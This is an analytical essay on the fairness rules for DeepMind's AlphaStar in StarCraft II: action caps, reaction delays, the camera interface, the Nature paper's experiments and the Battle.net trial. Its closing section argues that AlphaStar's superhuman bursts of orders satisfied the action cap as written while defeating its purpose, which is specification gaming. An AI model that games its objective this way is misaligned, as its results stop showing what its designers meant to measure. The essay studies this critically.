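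Irpan thought people were angry mainly because DeepMind had broken an "implicit contract". It had told viewers that AlphaStar's speed was within human limits, so they expected it to play like a very good professional. Then they saw it do something no professional could. He argued that people would have accepted AlphaStar using thousands of APM throughout if DeepMind had never claimed its speed was within human limits. This may explain the anger, but if AlphaStar had openly played at superhuman speed, its wins would have been even weaker evidence of good strategy.

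### AlphaStar without its bursts

A StarCraft II replay records every command each player gave, and the game can rerun those commands to recreate the match. Anyone can therefore check how fast AlphaStar acted, which units it controlled, and how the two armies and economies compared before a battle. A careful expert could go through all ten games and sort the battles AlphaStar won into those where it was behind and those where it already had the stronger army. Korzekwa thought a few months of study and his own software would have brought him closer to an answer, though he still expected some doubt about what counts as human performance.

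The replays cannot show what would have happened if AlphaStar had been slower, because MaNa's recorded orders would not change in response. If a researcher reran the Stalker battle with half of AlphaStar's orders removed, some Stalkers that originally survived would die, but MaNa would still follow his original orders, shooting at units that were no longer there and retreating from attacks that never came. After a few seconds, the rerun would be very weak evidence of how a slower AlphaStar would have done.

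Asking MaNa to replay the battle against a slowed-down AlphaStar would solve that problem, but a loss for AlphaStar still would not prove that it needed superhuman speed to beat professionals. It would be following a plan it had learned when it could act in faster bursts, and an agent trained with a lower limit might never have built so many Stalkers. The fair test is to train the program again under the lower limit and let it find a strategy that suits its new speed.

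Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, predicted the result of such a test. He wrote that if short bursts were limited to 700 APM, which he thought was about MaNa's level, AlphaStar's existing strategies would probably falter, but with enough time its training would find others that worked. He gave AlphaStar a better than even chance of still becoming very strong within a year. One viewer thought it could beat humans under any action limit that applied equally to both sides, while others doubted that it would win without its superior control of Stalkers. DeepMind did not publish results for agents trained with different limits until its *Nature* paper in October 2019.

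## The camera restriction and AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In the ten December games, the raw interface gave AlphaStar data at once on every unit that a human could have seen by moving the camera. Synced quotes David Silver as saying on the January broadcast that "ALL of that information is available to AlphaStar straight away". MaNa and TLO could get the same information only one screen at a time, and they had to use actions to reach it. Korzekwa adds that AlphaStar did not need to select a unit to get details about it.

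The day after the broadcast, Oriol Vinyals said that a game took about 1,000 moves without camera movements and could take two or three times as many with them. He said the camera was left out mainly because of the computation the extra moves would require. By his figures, camera movements would make up between half and two-thirds of all moves. People move the camera more than they need to, so the necessary share is smaller. But if the December limit of 300 actions a minute had counted camera movements, an agent that moved the camera as much as people do would have had only 100 to 150 actions a minute left for other actions.

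### Thirty switches a minute

DeepMind acknowledged that humans have to decide where to point the camera, but argued that AlphaStar also had an "implicit focus of attention". On average, its agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, a rate similar to MaNa's and TLO's. DeepMind did not define a switch, but presumably counted one each time an agent stopped giving orders in one part of the map and began giving them in another.

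AlphaStar could switch between areas as often as a human and still have more information about the game. Thirty switches a minute is one every two seconds. If a human fighting in three places moves the camera from one to the next at that rate, he is away from each battle for four seconds at a time and has to work out what has changed when he returns. AlphaStar could give its orders in the same sequence and at the same pace, but each observation gave it current information about all three battles. If a Stalker in one of them was about to die, AlphaStar could switch there in time to save it, while the human would have to guess when to go back.

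Like DeepMind's figures for speed and delay, this figure is an average over whole games, so it is of little use for judging the Stalker battle in MaNa's fourth game. Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* quotes the commentator RotterdaM saying "that's not human" as he pointed out Stalkers to the top left, top right and south.

### The exhibition game

After the December matches, DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar with the camera interface for seven days. This version received data only about what was on its screen and could aim orders only at places there. DeepMind had not tested it against a professional before MaNa played it live on 24 January 2019, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

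One viewer thought AlphaStar's build order was perfect for about the first eight minutes. By then AlphaStar had three bases to MaNa's two, and the viewer believed a professional who took over its position could have won easily.

MaNa then began raiding AlphaStar's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop units behind the enemy's defences and pick them up again. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home. The Warp Prism flew out of sight, then came back once the army had set off again. Stalkers can shoot at flying units, so a good human player would normally leave a few of them at home and send the rest of the army to attack.

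Synced reports that the commentator Artosis recognised the plan as it unfolded and said MaNa could gain the advantage if he kept luring AlphaStar back. MaNa also had an observer, an invisible scout, watching AlphaStar's army. Artosis said AlphaStar either didn't know about the observer or didn't care.

The raids gave MaNa time to build a stronger force while AlphaStar moved its army back and forth and its economy slowed. The same viewer noted that MaNa had two levels of weapon upgrades in his final attack, while AlphaStar had none and still relied on basic units.

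### Why AlphaStar lost

People have blamed AlphaStar's loss to MaNa on the camera restriction, the short training, and a weakness that AlphaStar might have had all along. Korzekwa suspected that the camera restriction and the short training mattered most.

He supported the camera explanation by noting that AlphaStar seemed less able than before to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. With the camera, it had to remember what was happening elsewhere, so keeping the army together may have been easier. Some viewers also thought it controlled its units less well than in December.

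Others doubted that the camera had much to do with the loss. An Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* argued that the camera did not seem to directly explain AlphaStar's failure to deal with the Warp Prism, though it might have made AlphaStar play worse in general. Shamus Young, who had complained about AlphaStar's view of the whole map, did not think that losing this view caused the defeat either, according to his article in The Escapist, *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*. AlphaStar noticed the Warp Prism but sent far too many units after it. The camera could still have contributed, because an agent that cannot see two places at once may find it harder to judge how many units each one needs.

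The evidence on training is also mixed. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the camera version, and they lost almost every time to the agents that played MaNa in December, which had trained for a week longer. Another week might therefore have helped the camera version a lot. GamesBeat reported an even larger gap, saying the camera version had played the equivalent of about 20 years of StarCraft instead of 200, but 200 years was the most that any December agent had played, not the average. The camera version also trained against the league that DeepMind had already built, so it could learn from strong opponents from the beginning, and its seven days of training were probably more effective than the league's first seven.

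The best evidence for an older weakness is TLO's remark that his December opponents overreacted to small raids. Those agents could see the whole map, so the camera restriction cannot be the only cause. But they had trained for only a week, and more training might have fixed this. The agents that beat MaNa in December had trained for longer, but it isn't known how they would have handled repeated Warp Prism raids. An agent in the league learns to counter a tactic only if other agents use it.

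Korzekwa found similar problems in replays from summer 2019, when AlphaStar was playing anonymously online. Players shared games in which their suspected AI opponents trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded into a dangerous passage to reach one well-placed enemy, or stuck to a plan that was not working. He took this to suggest that the agents tend not to learn defences against such tricks, although he could not tell whether longer training would fix that. These agents also used a camera, so the replays do not settle the question.

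MaNa also knew more about AlphaStar than he had in December, after playing five games against it and having five weeks to think about them. The camera version was a new agent, but if it shared habits with the earlier agents, he was better prepared to exploit them.

When a member of the public suggested to DeepMind that the camera was not to blame, Silver replied that it was hard to say why AlphaStar won or lost any single game. He said MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but it could have come from the camera, less training time, different opponents or something else. This was a fair answer, because five wins and a loss would not have been surprising even if AlphaStar had not changed. An agent with an 80% chance of beating MaNa in each game would win five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and lose the next game one time in five. AlphaStar's repeated mistake is more informative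 than the result, because it suggests that MaNa could have won the same way again.

### DeepMind's internal ratings

DeepMind's comparison of two new agents, one using the raw interface and one using the camera, is better evidence about the camera than one game. Both agents trained in the same way for seven days. The camera agent started behind but caught up quickly, and both passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above its estimates for TLO (as Protoss) and MaNa. This suggests that having to use the camera weakened AlphaStar only slightly once it had learned how.

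However, these ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents. If none of those opponents raided repeatedly with a Warp Prism, an agent that could not handle such raids would lose no rating points for it. A weakness that all the agents shared would not show up in the ratings, but a human could still find it.

This makes it hard to use the ratings as DeepMind did, as evidence that the raw interface was not responsible for AlphaStar's December wins. If the ratings were a good predictor of results against humans, the camera agent should have been a clear favourite against MaNa, and neither the camera nor the short training would explain its loss very well. If they were a poor predictor, they could not show how much the whole-map view had helped against him in December. DeepMind could have learned more by asking MaNa to play several games against each of the two new agents. It published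 no such test, and wrote that it hoped to evaluate a fully trained camera version later.

### The comparison in *Nature*

The *Nature* paper of October 2019 includes another test of the camera. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with and without it and played them against the "elite" opponent that comes with StarCraft II:

| Interface | Win rate against the built-in elite opponent |
|---|---|
| Camera | 87% |
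| No camera | 96% |

The camera agent lost 13% of its games and the agent without a camera lost 4%, so the camera more than tripled the loss rate. Under StarCraft II's rating formula, an 87% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 640 points over the opponent, and a 96% win rate to about 995. With a gap of roughly 355 points, the agent without a camera would beat the other about 73% of the time. This conversion is rough because the formula describes games between people.

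The test also provides little evidence about AlphaStar at full strength. Both agents had learned only by imitating human games, without the reinforcement learning that made AlphaStar good enough to play professionals. Their opponent was much weaker than MaNa. DeepMind had earlier rated it at about the level of a human in Gold, the third-lowest of the seven leagues.

The result can be consistent with the internal ratings from January, in which the two interfaces were almost equal. In imitation learning, an agent learns to predict where people move the camera, but gets no reward for finding useful information. Reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to look in the right places, which could explain why the camera agent in January started behind and then caught up. The *Nature* paper does not repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much the camera still weakened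 the final AlphaStar, though the effect was probably smaller than the 87% and 96% suggest.

### What the camera still allowed

The camera in the *Nature* paper covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 units of game distance, and AlphaStar must use an action to move it. Vinyals and colleagues list the data and commands available to the program in detail, and these still differ from what a human has:

| | Human player | AlphaStar with the camera |
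|---|---|---|
| Selecting its own units | Clicks on them, draws a box around them or recalls a saved control group | Can select any set of units anywhere on the map |
| Aiming orders outside the view | Clicks on the small minimap | Can aim some orders at any location, more accurately than a human |
| Visible enemies outside the view | Marks on the minimap | A list entry for each, with its owner and position |
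| Enemies inside the view | Has to estimate or remember some details, such as armour upgrades and the time until the next attack | Receives these details as data, along with exact health, shields and energy |
| Units hidden behind other units | Has to infer that they are there | Receives them in the list |
| Cloaked enemies inside the view | A faint shimmer, which is easy to miss | A list entry, without most of the unit's details |

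AlphaStar could aim only some orders outside its view. To place a building, for example, it had to move the camera there first. The January version was more restricted and, according to DeepMind, could aim orders only at places on its screen. Loosening this restriction arguably made the interface more human, because people can send an army across the map by clicking on the minimap, though less precisely than AlphaStar could.

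Inside the camera view, AlphaStar was less accurate than a person at targeting locations, because it chose points on a 256 by 256 grid that was no finer inside the view than outside it. This would matter for a carefully placed retreat, but it would not make AlphaStar miss an enemy, because it could target the unit itself instead of a location.

The restrictions on information outside the camera apply to enemy units. The paper mentions none for AlphaStar's own units, so AlphaStar apparently still knew how badly damaged each of them was, wherever it was fighting. A human player can get some of this information by selecting a control group, but has to think of doing so. The information would be useful when Stalkers are fighting in three places, the situation that caused so much argument in December.

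Vinyals said that DeepMind had at first left out the shimmer that cloaked units produce, then added a feature that marked any position with a cloaked unit. AlphaStar still needed a detector, a unit or building that reveals cloaked enemies, before it could attack them directly. But it could use the feature to decide when to build one, or to recognize that an opponent was watching. With a view of the whole map, an agent with this feature would notice every shimmer within sight of its units. The camera limited it to those on the screen. Human players have the same limit, but they can also miss a shimmer that is on the screen.

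Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar could select units more flexibly than people and aim more accurately outside the camera view, but they say that in practice it "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", because its training kept it close to human play. They cite TLO, a co-author who advised DeepMind. He wrote that AlphaStar felt "very fair" and that, with the camera, it did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once.

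TLO's statement is good evidence that the camera limited AlphaStar's attention more, because he had also played the version without one. It is weaker evidence about selection and aiming, which he does not discuss separately. Korzekwa noticed that the suspected AlphaStar accounts online never used control groups, which he had not seen from any strong human player. AlphaStar did not need them because it could select units directly. It may have chosen much the same groups as a person would, as the reply in *Nature* implies, but it did not have to set them up in advance or remember which key recalled them. DeepMind did not publish a test in which AlphaStar had to select units as humans do.

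The reply also does not cover the exact health values, reload times and cloaked units in AlphaStar's input. Imitating people would discourage AlphaStar from giving strange orders, but it could still use precise data to time ordinary ones, such as pulling back a unit just before it dies.

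## The revised limits for AlphaStar's online games in 2019

In December 2018, AlphaStar could take up to 50 actions in five seconds, with further limits over longer periods. For the online games that began in July 2019, DeepMind replaced these limits with a single maximum of 22 "non-duplicate" actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues write that a "monitoring layer" between AlphaStar and the game enforced this maximum.

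### What counts as one of the 22

DeepMind's October 2019 announcement defines an agent action as a selection of units, an ability and a target. Sending three Stalkers to attack an Immortal uses one of the 22 allowed actions, though the game's counter can record it as up to three. Moving the camera also uses one, although the game's counter doesn't include it.

| | December 2018 | Online games, 2019 |
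|---|---|---|
| Agent actions allowed in five seconds | 50 | 22 |
| Agent actions allowed in a minute | 300 | 264 |
| Highest five-second reading these allow on the game's counter | 1,800 APM | 792 APM |
| Camera moves | Not needed | Count towards the limit |

The five-second allowance fell by more than half and the one-minute allowance by only 12%, so DeepMind had clearly aimed the change at bursts. AlphaStar could still use its actions unevenly within the five seconds. The game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so if AlphaStar acted on every step, it would use all 22 actions in one second and then have to stop for four seconds. That burst would be much smaller than one of 50 actions.

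Over a full minute, the new rule was stricter than the drop from 300 to 264 actions suggests, because AlphaStar had to use some of the 264 to move the camera. If it had moved the camera as much as people do, it would have had between 88 and 132 actions a minute left for everything else, based on Oriol Vinyals's January estimate.

However, the two caps may not count actions in the same way. In January Vinyals described a limit on all agent actions, whereas the *Nature* paper limits only "non-duplicate" actions and does not define a duplicate. If repeated commands did not count towards the new cap, it was looser than it looks. AlphaStar's peak speed as Zerg suggests that they did not count. It reached 1,192 APM on the game's counter, well above the 792 that 22 actions can produce, although the game may have measured the peak over less than five seconds. AlphaStar could also set each action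 to be issued several times, which would suit a Zerg player turning many larvae into soldiers at once. A human does the same by holding down a key, so this exception probably gave AlphaStar little advantage in battle.

Blizzard Entertainment described slightly different rules to players than those in the *Nature* paper. In its July announcement, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, it mentioned caps on effective actions "per minute and per second", tighter than those in the January demonstration. The *Nature* paper describes no limit for a single second. Blizzard also told players that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its camera view and learned nothing about opponents outside it. In the paper, AlphaStar can send units anywhere on the map, and it receives the positions of visible enemies outside the camera. Blizzard had warned that the plans might change, and it may have simplified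 them for a general audience. But if the paper describes the rules used throughout the trial, players who opted in faced a somewhat more capable opponent than Blizzard had described.

### Reaction time

AlphaStar's reaction time had two parts. The first was a delay of about 110 ms between observing the game and its action taking effect, caused by the connection and the time needed to process the data and compute a response. The second was the wait before it observed the game again, whose length AlphaStar chose in advance. These waits averaged 370 ms but could last several seconds, and AlphaStar could not cut them short. If an enemy appeared just after AlphaStar had chosen to wait two seconds, AlphaStar would take more than two seconds to respond.

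Counting half of the average wait, as in the 225 ms estimate for December, gives:

370 / 2 + 110 = 295 ms

AlphaStar had therefore become slower and, as before, irregular waits made the true average somewhat longer. A diagram in the *Nature* paper gives the chosen wait as only about 200 ms. That may be a typical value, since a few very long waits would raise the average.

The revised limits still set no minimum reaction time. AlphaStar could choose to observe the game again after a single 45 ms step, and it would then respond to an unexpected event within about 110 to 155 ms, faster than people can. The cap on actions prevented it from acting at that pace for more than about a second at a time.

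The 110 ms delay came from the equipment, and a faster computer would have shortened it, although Vinyals and colleagues include the delays among the constraints they "chose to impose". AlphaStar also trained without this delay but had to play people with it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's reflexes to the speed of experienced players, a description that fits the cap on actions better than the delays.

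### How fast AlphaStar played online

Vinyals and colleagues published the speeds of AlphaStar and of human players in the Battle.net games, as the game measured them. In the table, "high" is the speed that each side exceeded in only one measurement in a thousand.

| Race and measure | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar high | Human high | AlphaStar maximum | Human maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
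| Terran, APM | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 | 755 | 890 |
| Terran, effective APM | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss, APM | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Protoss, effective APM | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, APM | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 | 1,192 | 4,199 |
| Zerg, effective APM | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute (APM) than people on average, but about 91% of its actions as Terran and Protoss and 81% as Zerg were effective, compared with 65 to 71% for people. As a result, its average effective APM was slightly higher than theirs with all three races.

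The paper says that AlphaStar's peaks were "substantially lower than those of humans", and the table supports this. But the human maximums are a poor measure of how fast hands can move, because an effective APM of 4,166 is 69 actions a second, which a Zerg player can reach only by holding down a key. The figures in the "high" columns are less extreme but probably also include some actions made by holding down a key.

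These figures also combine combat with the rest of the game. Korzekwa's upper limit for people in combat was 400 to 450 APM, while AlphaStar's high figure as Protoss was 537 APM, or 503 effective. If it reached those speeds in battle, it still fought a little faster than the fastest people in his sample. But it no longer had the extreme bursts of the December games, in which viewers reported more than 1,000 APM sustained for five seconds. Online, the Protoss agent never went above 621 APM.

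### The experiment with different caps

The *Nature* paper also reports the test that critics had wanted in January, in which DeepMind trained agents under different action limits. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, Kairos Junction, and trained for much less time than the final AlphaStar. Each then played 11,000 games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents, including early members of the full league and some that DeepMind had trained to follow 17 particular strategies, such as building flying units early.

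Vinyals and colleagues express the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. A bot that never acts has a rating of zero. They give two formulas for the chance that a player with a lead of *d* points will win, and treat them as approximately equal:

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/400)) ≈ Φ(*d*/400)

The two actually differ by several percentage points over much of the range, so the last column below gives the results of both.

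| Cap, as a share of the normal one | Agent actions in five seconds | Elo rating | Expected win rate of the normally capped agent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10% | About 2 | 1,145 | 73–84% |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 | 58–62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58–63% |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 | 59–64% |

Halving the cap made almost no difference, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the agent's rating by only 121 points. Performance dropped sharply at a tenth of the normal cap, about 26 actions a minute. Even then, the agent had a much higher rating than the game's built-in elite opponent (603). It also outranked an agent with the full cap that had learned only by imitating people (936), so learning from wins and losses raised the rating more than allowing ten times as many actions did.

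More surprisingly, the agents with looser caps were worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that this is "possibly" because an agent with more actions may spend its training refining micro instead of learning varied strategies, but they did not measure how varied the agents' strategies were under each cap. The explanation is plausible, because perfecting a Stalker attack brings quick wins against opponents that cannot respond to it, and an agent that keeps winning this way is under less pressure to learn other strategies.

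The penalty for departing from human play may also have held back the faster agents by discouraging speeds that no human has. The short training may have held them back too, since an agent with more possible actions may need longer to learn how to use them. The paper gives one rating for each cap and does not show how much ratings vary when the same training is repeated. The 11,000 games make each agent's rating precise, but another agent trained under the same cap could have been 50 or 100 points better or worse. The fall from 1,540 to 1,392 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that extra speed hurt performance, although the results hardly suggest that it helped much.

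#### What the experiment says about December

In January a member of the public asked whether AlphaStar could still beat humans through better strategy if it were limited to about 50 APM. The closest tests used agents at 10% and 25% of the normal cap, or about 26 and 66 agent actions a minute, although the game's counter could register these as up to 79 and 198 APM. The agent at 10% was much weaker than the one with the normal cap, but the agent at 25% was nearly as strong, so critics who thought AlphaStar's approach could work only with superhuman bursts were probably wrong.

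The results also count against Aleksi Pietikäinen's theory that AlphaStar needed the high December cap because it had copied so much useless clicking from people. In a separate test, Vinyals and colleagues had the imitation-only agent play against itself under different limits and found that the normal limit did not weaken it. An agent with human clicking habits could therefore manage with 22 actions in five seconds, at least if repeated clicks did not count.

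None of this shows how the December games would have gone under the lower cap. The closest comparison is the 200% agent, which was allowed 44 actions in five seconds, compared with 50 in December, but it was trained separately, used a camera and played against other programs. The agents that played MaNa had learned their strategies under a limit that allowed faster bursts, so speed may well have decided those games even though AlphaStar could have learned to do without it.

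### The trial on Battle.net

Blizzard invited European players to opt in through a window in the game, and most did. The normal matchmaking system chose their opponents, and nobody knew when they were playing AlphaStar. A game against it changed a player's MMR like any other. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

DeepMind used four of the seven maps then available: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks before testing, and DeepMind kept to the maps AlphaStar had trained on instead of retraining it. This restriction gave AlphaStar less of an advantage than playing on a single map had in December, because human players can also exclude up to three of the seven.

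DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages. The version trained only by imitation played 30 games with each race and reached an average rating of 3,699. A version with 27 days of further training played 60 games with each race and finished in the top 0.5% of players. The final version, after 44 days, played 30 games with each race.

AlphaStar played anonymously in the middle test, but players identified it after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. Scientific American reported that players had noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and had seen actions in the replays that would be extremely hard or impossible for a person. So the new limits had not made AlphaStar's play look entirely human, although play can look inhuman without having an unfair advantage. The lack of control groups that Korzekwa noticed,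 for example, reflects how AlphaStar selected units more than how well it fought.

For the final test DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched them regularly. AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | Won 11 of 14 | Won 4 of 4 | Won 10 of 12 | Won 25 of 30 |
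| Terran | 6,048 | Won 4 of 8 | Won 4 of 7 | Won 10 of 15 | Won 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | Won 8 of 14 | Won 5 of 10 | Won 5 of 6 | Won 18 of 30 |

AlphaStar's ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. Based on the percentiles in the paper, about 60 of those players were rated higher than the Protoss agent, 130 higher than the Terran agent and 220 higher than the Zerg agent. The Zerg agent was therefore close to the cutoff for Grandmaster, which has 200 places.

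Because the final version of AlphaStar used several accounts, Vinyals and colleagues calculated its ratings from its results using Blizzard's formula, instead of taking them from Battle.net. They checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, almost the same as his Battle.net average of 6,336. AlphaStar was about as good as TLO when it played Protoss, since its rating of 6,275 means it should beat a player rated 6,334 in about 46% of games.

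AlphaStar's ratings are less certain than TLO's because it played so few games. According to the paper, Blizzard and professional players thought 60 games would be enough to rate a new professional to within 50 points. Under the rating formula, though, the standard error is at least 130 points after 30 games and more than 90 after 60. With all three races, AlphaStar was clearly far above ordinary players, but its exact rank within Grandmaster is uncertain.

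Anonymity stopped players from changing their usual play to beat a program, but it also stopped them from learning its habits over several games, as MaNa had before his January win. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher in Canada who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. He called it the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

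Compared with December, AlphaStar had slower bursts and a camera, but it also had more training and a new league with agents trained to find its weaknesses. The trial therefore can't show how much the limits weakened it, though it does show that a program without the December bursts could compete with professionals. Irpan had given AlphaStar a better than even chance of becoming very strong again within a year under a tighter limit, and it did so in about nine months.

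### Who approved the rules

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers. They developed the conditions with professional players and Blizzard staff, and the paper says a professional player, TLO, approved them. He said AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but didn't feel superhuman, "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He thought AlphaStar was better than people in some ways and worse in others.

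TLO was well placed to judge, because he had played the December version and knew how professionals train and compete. But his approval was not independent, because he had helped design the limits and was an author of the paper. His wording also sets a fairly low standard. A person could theoretically carry out almost any short series of orders once, but it is much harder to do so in every battle without mistakes.

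DeepMind's announcement also quotes MaNa, who said the caps and the camera "now make for compelling games", though he could still spot weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, said AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals but a style entirely its own. Neither was an author of the paper, but DeepMind thanked both for their advice. Their comments are good evidence that the new version felt fairer to strong players. DeepMind did not ask a panel of independent players to approve the rules.

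### Serral at BlizzCon

Two days after the paper came out, Blizzard let the public knowingly play against AlphaStar. It set up computers for this at BlizzCon, its convention in Anaheim, California, on 1 and 2 November, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*.

Serral, the 2018 world champion, was among those who played AlphaStar, which beat him in four of five games, according to spectators. It reportedly won three games as Protoss and one as Zerg, and lost as Terran when it kept building units suited to countering an early Zerg attack after Serral had moved on to stronger units. Churchill had described this kind of weakness, but the reported wins are hard to reconcile with his view that AlphaStar was nowhere near world-champion level.

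The games were informal, however. Serral reportedly played without a warm-up or his own equipment, which matters because players depend on practised hand movements. Another strong player at the event reportedly won seven of his ten games and had largely worked out how AlphaStar played by the end. It is also unclear whether AlphaStar played there under exactly the same limits as on Battle.net, so the result is weak evidence of how it compared with the best players under the revised rules.

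## What the rules left unspecified, and whether that was specification gaming

Vinyals and colleagues wrote that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time games between people and computers. Canaan and colleagues explain why fairness is less of a problem in board games. A human assistant entered the board position into AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and placed its stones. Replacing the assistant with a camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match any fairer. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players also compete at seeing the game and carrying out their moves, so someone has to decide how a program does both.

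| | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, online in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | One action per hero every 133 ms; no separate cap | 50 agent actions in five seconds, 300 in a minute | 22 "non-duplicate" agent actions in five seconds |
| Delay | 167–267 ms, average 217 ms | Average 350 ms by DeepMind's count; no set minimum | About 110 ms, plus a wait that the program chose (average 370 ms); no set minimum |
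| Precision | No added error | No added error | No added error; locations on a 256 by 256 grid |
| View | All visible units at once | All visible units at once | Full details inside a camera view; positions of visible enemies elsewhere |
| Version of the game | 17 of 117 heroes; no summons or illusions | All units, but only Protoss and one map | All units and races; four of seven maps |
| Who approved the rules | OpenAI; no known outside approval | DeepMind, after consulting TLO and Blizzard | DeepMind, with professionals and Blizzard staff; TLO, a co-author, approved the play |

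A human player in a hurry may click on the wrong Stalker or on the ground beside it, but no rule gave either program a comparable risk. The rules also left preparation unequal. AlphaStar had learned from a large collection of human replays, but TLO and MaNa had no AlphaStar games to study before December. Canaan and colleagues note that Garry Kasparov complained of the same disadvantage against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat him in 1997.

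Canaan and colleagues also point out a double standard. People call it skill when a human player knows more, calculates further ahead or stays calmer than an opponent, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. The researchers conclude that a completely fair match would need a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. That is probably true, but the limits only have to suit what the match is meant to show, and people wanted these matches to show different things.

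### Three aims for a fair-play rule

Some critics wanted programs to see, react and move no better than a human body allows. Others wanted programs to win only by making better decisions. Limits for this second purpose can be much stricter than human ability, because they are meant to take speed out of the comparison. A rule can also keep the game as its designers balanced it, so that units, heroes and tactics have roughly the value they have when people play each other.

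Canaan and colleagues use robot soccer as an example of preserving a game. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed that robots playing against people should not run much faster than a person and should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots won under these limits, most people would agree that they had won at soccer rather than at a similar game.

DeepMind appealed to all three aims. The *Nature* paper mentions the physical limits of human players and warns that removing them changes the game. Oriol Vinyals said that winning through very high APM would not measure AlphaStar's capabilities. These aims often support the same rule, but they can lead to different judgments of the same play.

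How to judge AlphaStar's control of its Stalkers in the fourth game against MaNa depends on what the limits were for. If the aim is equal physical conditions, the test is whether a person could have given those orders as quickly and accurately. If the aim is to isolate decisions, that hardly matters, because a battle won by speed reveals little about either player's judgement. But this depends on what counts as a decision. The former semi-professional who replied to Korzekwa's study thought that the skill in StarCraft was working out the right orders quickly, which would make AlphaStar's burst of orders a long series of good decisions. If the aim is to preserve the game as designed, the problem is that Stalkers beat Immortals. Two uncapped copies of AlphaStar could play each other under equal conditions without playing the game that Blizzard balanced.

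The whole-map view breaks equal physical conditions, since no person can have it. Its effect on a test of decisions is less clear. DeepMind could have defended the view as removing a chore, since chess players see the whole board and chess is still considered a good test of judgement. But Vinyals and colleagues write that the camera imposes an "economy of attention", and choosing what to look at is also a decision. The view also changes the game as designed by weakening raids on distant bases, which are more effective when the defender has to look away from another battle to stop them.

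The verdicts on the 17-hero draft are almost the opposite. Both teams chose from the same heroes, so the limit gave neither side a physical advantage, though OpenAI Five had far more practice with that pool. It allowed a good test of the remaining decisions, such as when to fight or retreat, but not of drafting from the full roster. The resulting game was far from the one Valve designed, because 100 heroes were missing.

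Asking which program had the fairer rules therefore makes little sense without naming an aim. In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues list OpenAI Five's simplified rules, restricted heroes, hard-coded subsystems and lack of a camera. They call AlphaStar the first program to reach the highest league of a widespread professional esport "without simplification of the game". That description reasonably fits the version that played online, apart from its restriction to four maps, but it does not fit the December version, which played one race on one map.

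### The case for calling the bursts specification gaming

AlphaStar's bursts of rapid actions in December seem to fit Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, which is satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. As far as anyone can tell, AlphaStar stayed within the cap of 50 agent actions in five seconds. DeepMind had set the cap to keep speed from deciding the games, yet AlphaStar won the Stalker battle with unit control that no human could match. Training rewarded such play because a win earned the same +1 however AlphaStar achieved it.

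One objection is that the cap was only a constraint, while AlphaStar's objective was to win. The robot arm that turned its block upside down collected its reward without stacking anything, whereas AlphaStar's wins over MaNa were real wins under the rules of StarCraft II. But the cap was part of the training environment, which Krakovna and colleagues count as part of the specification. DeepMind also wanted the wins to reflect good judgement, and the bursts made them much weaker evidence of that.

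The loophole was also easy to see. When Vinyals explained the cap, a member of the public quickly pointed out that it allowed such bursts. The evidence suggests that DeepMind had overlooked this rather than knowingly permitted it. Vinyals said the values came from human statistics, so his team probably believed that they kept AlphaStar within human limits, and DeepMind later cut the five-second allowance by more than half. Even an obvious loophole can lead to specification gaming. In the block-stacking task, for example, the designers could have worked out beforehand that turning a block over raises its bottom face.

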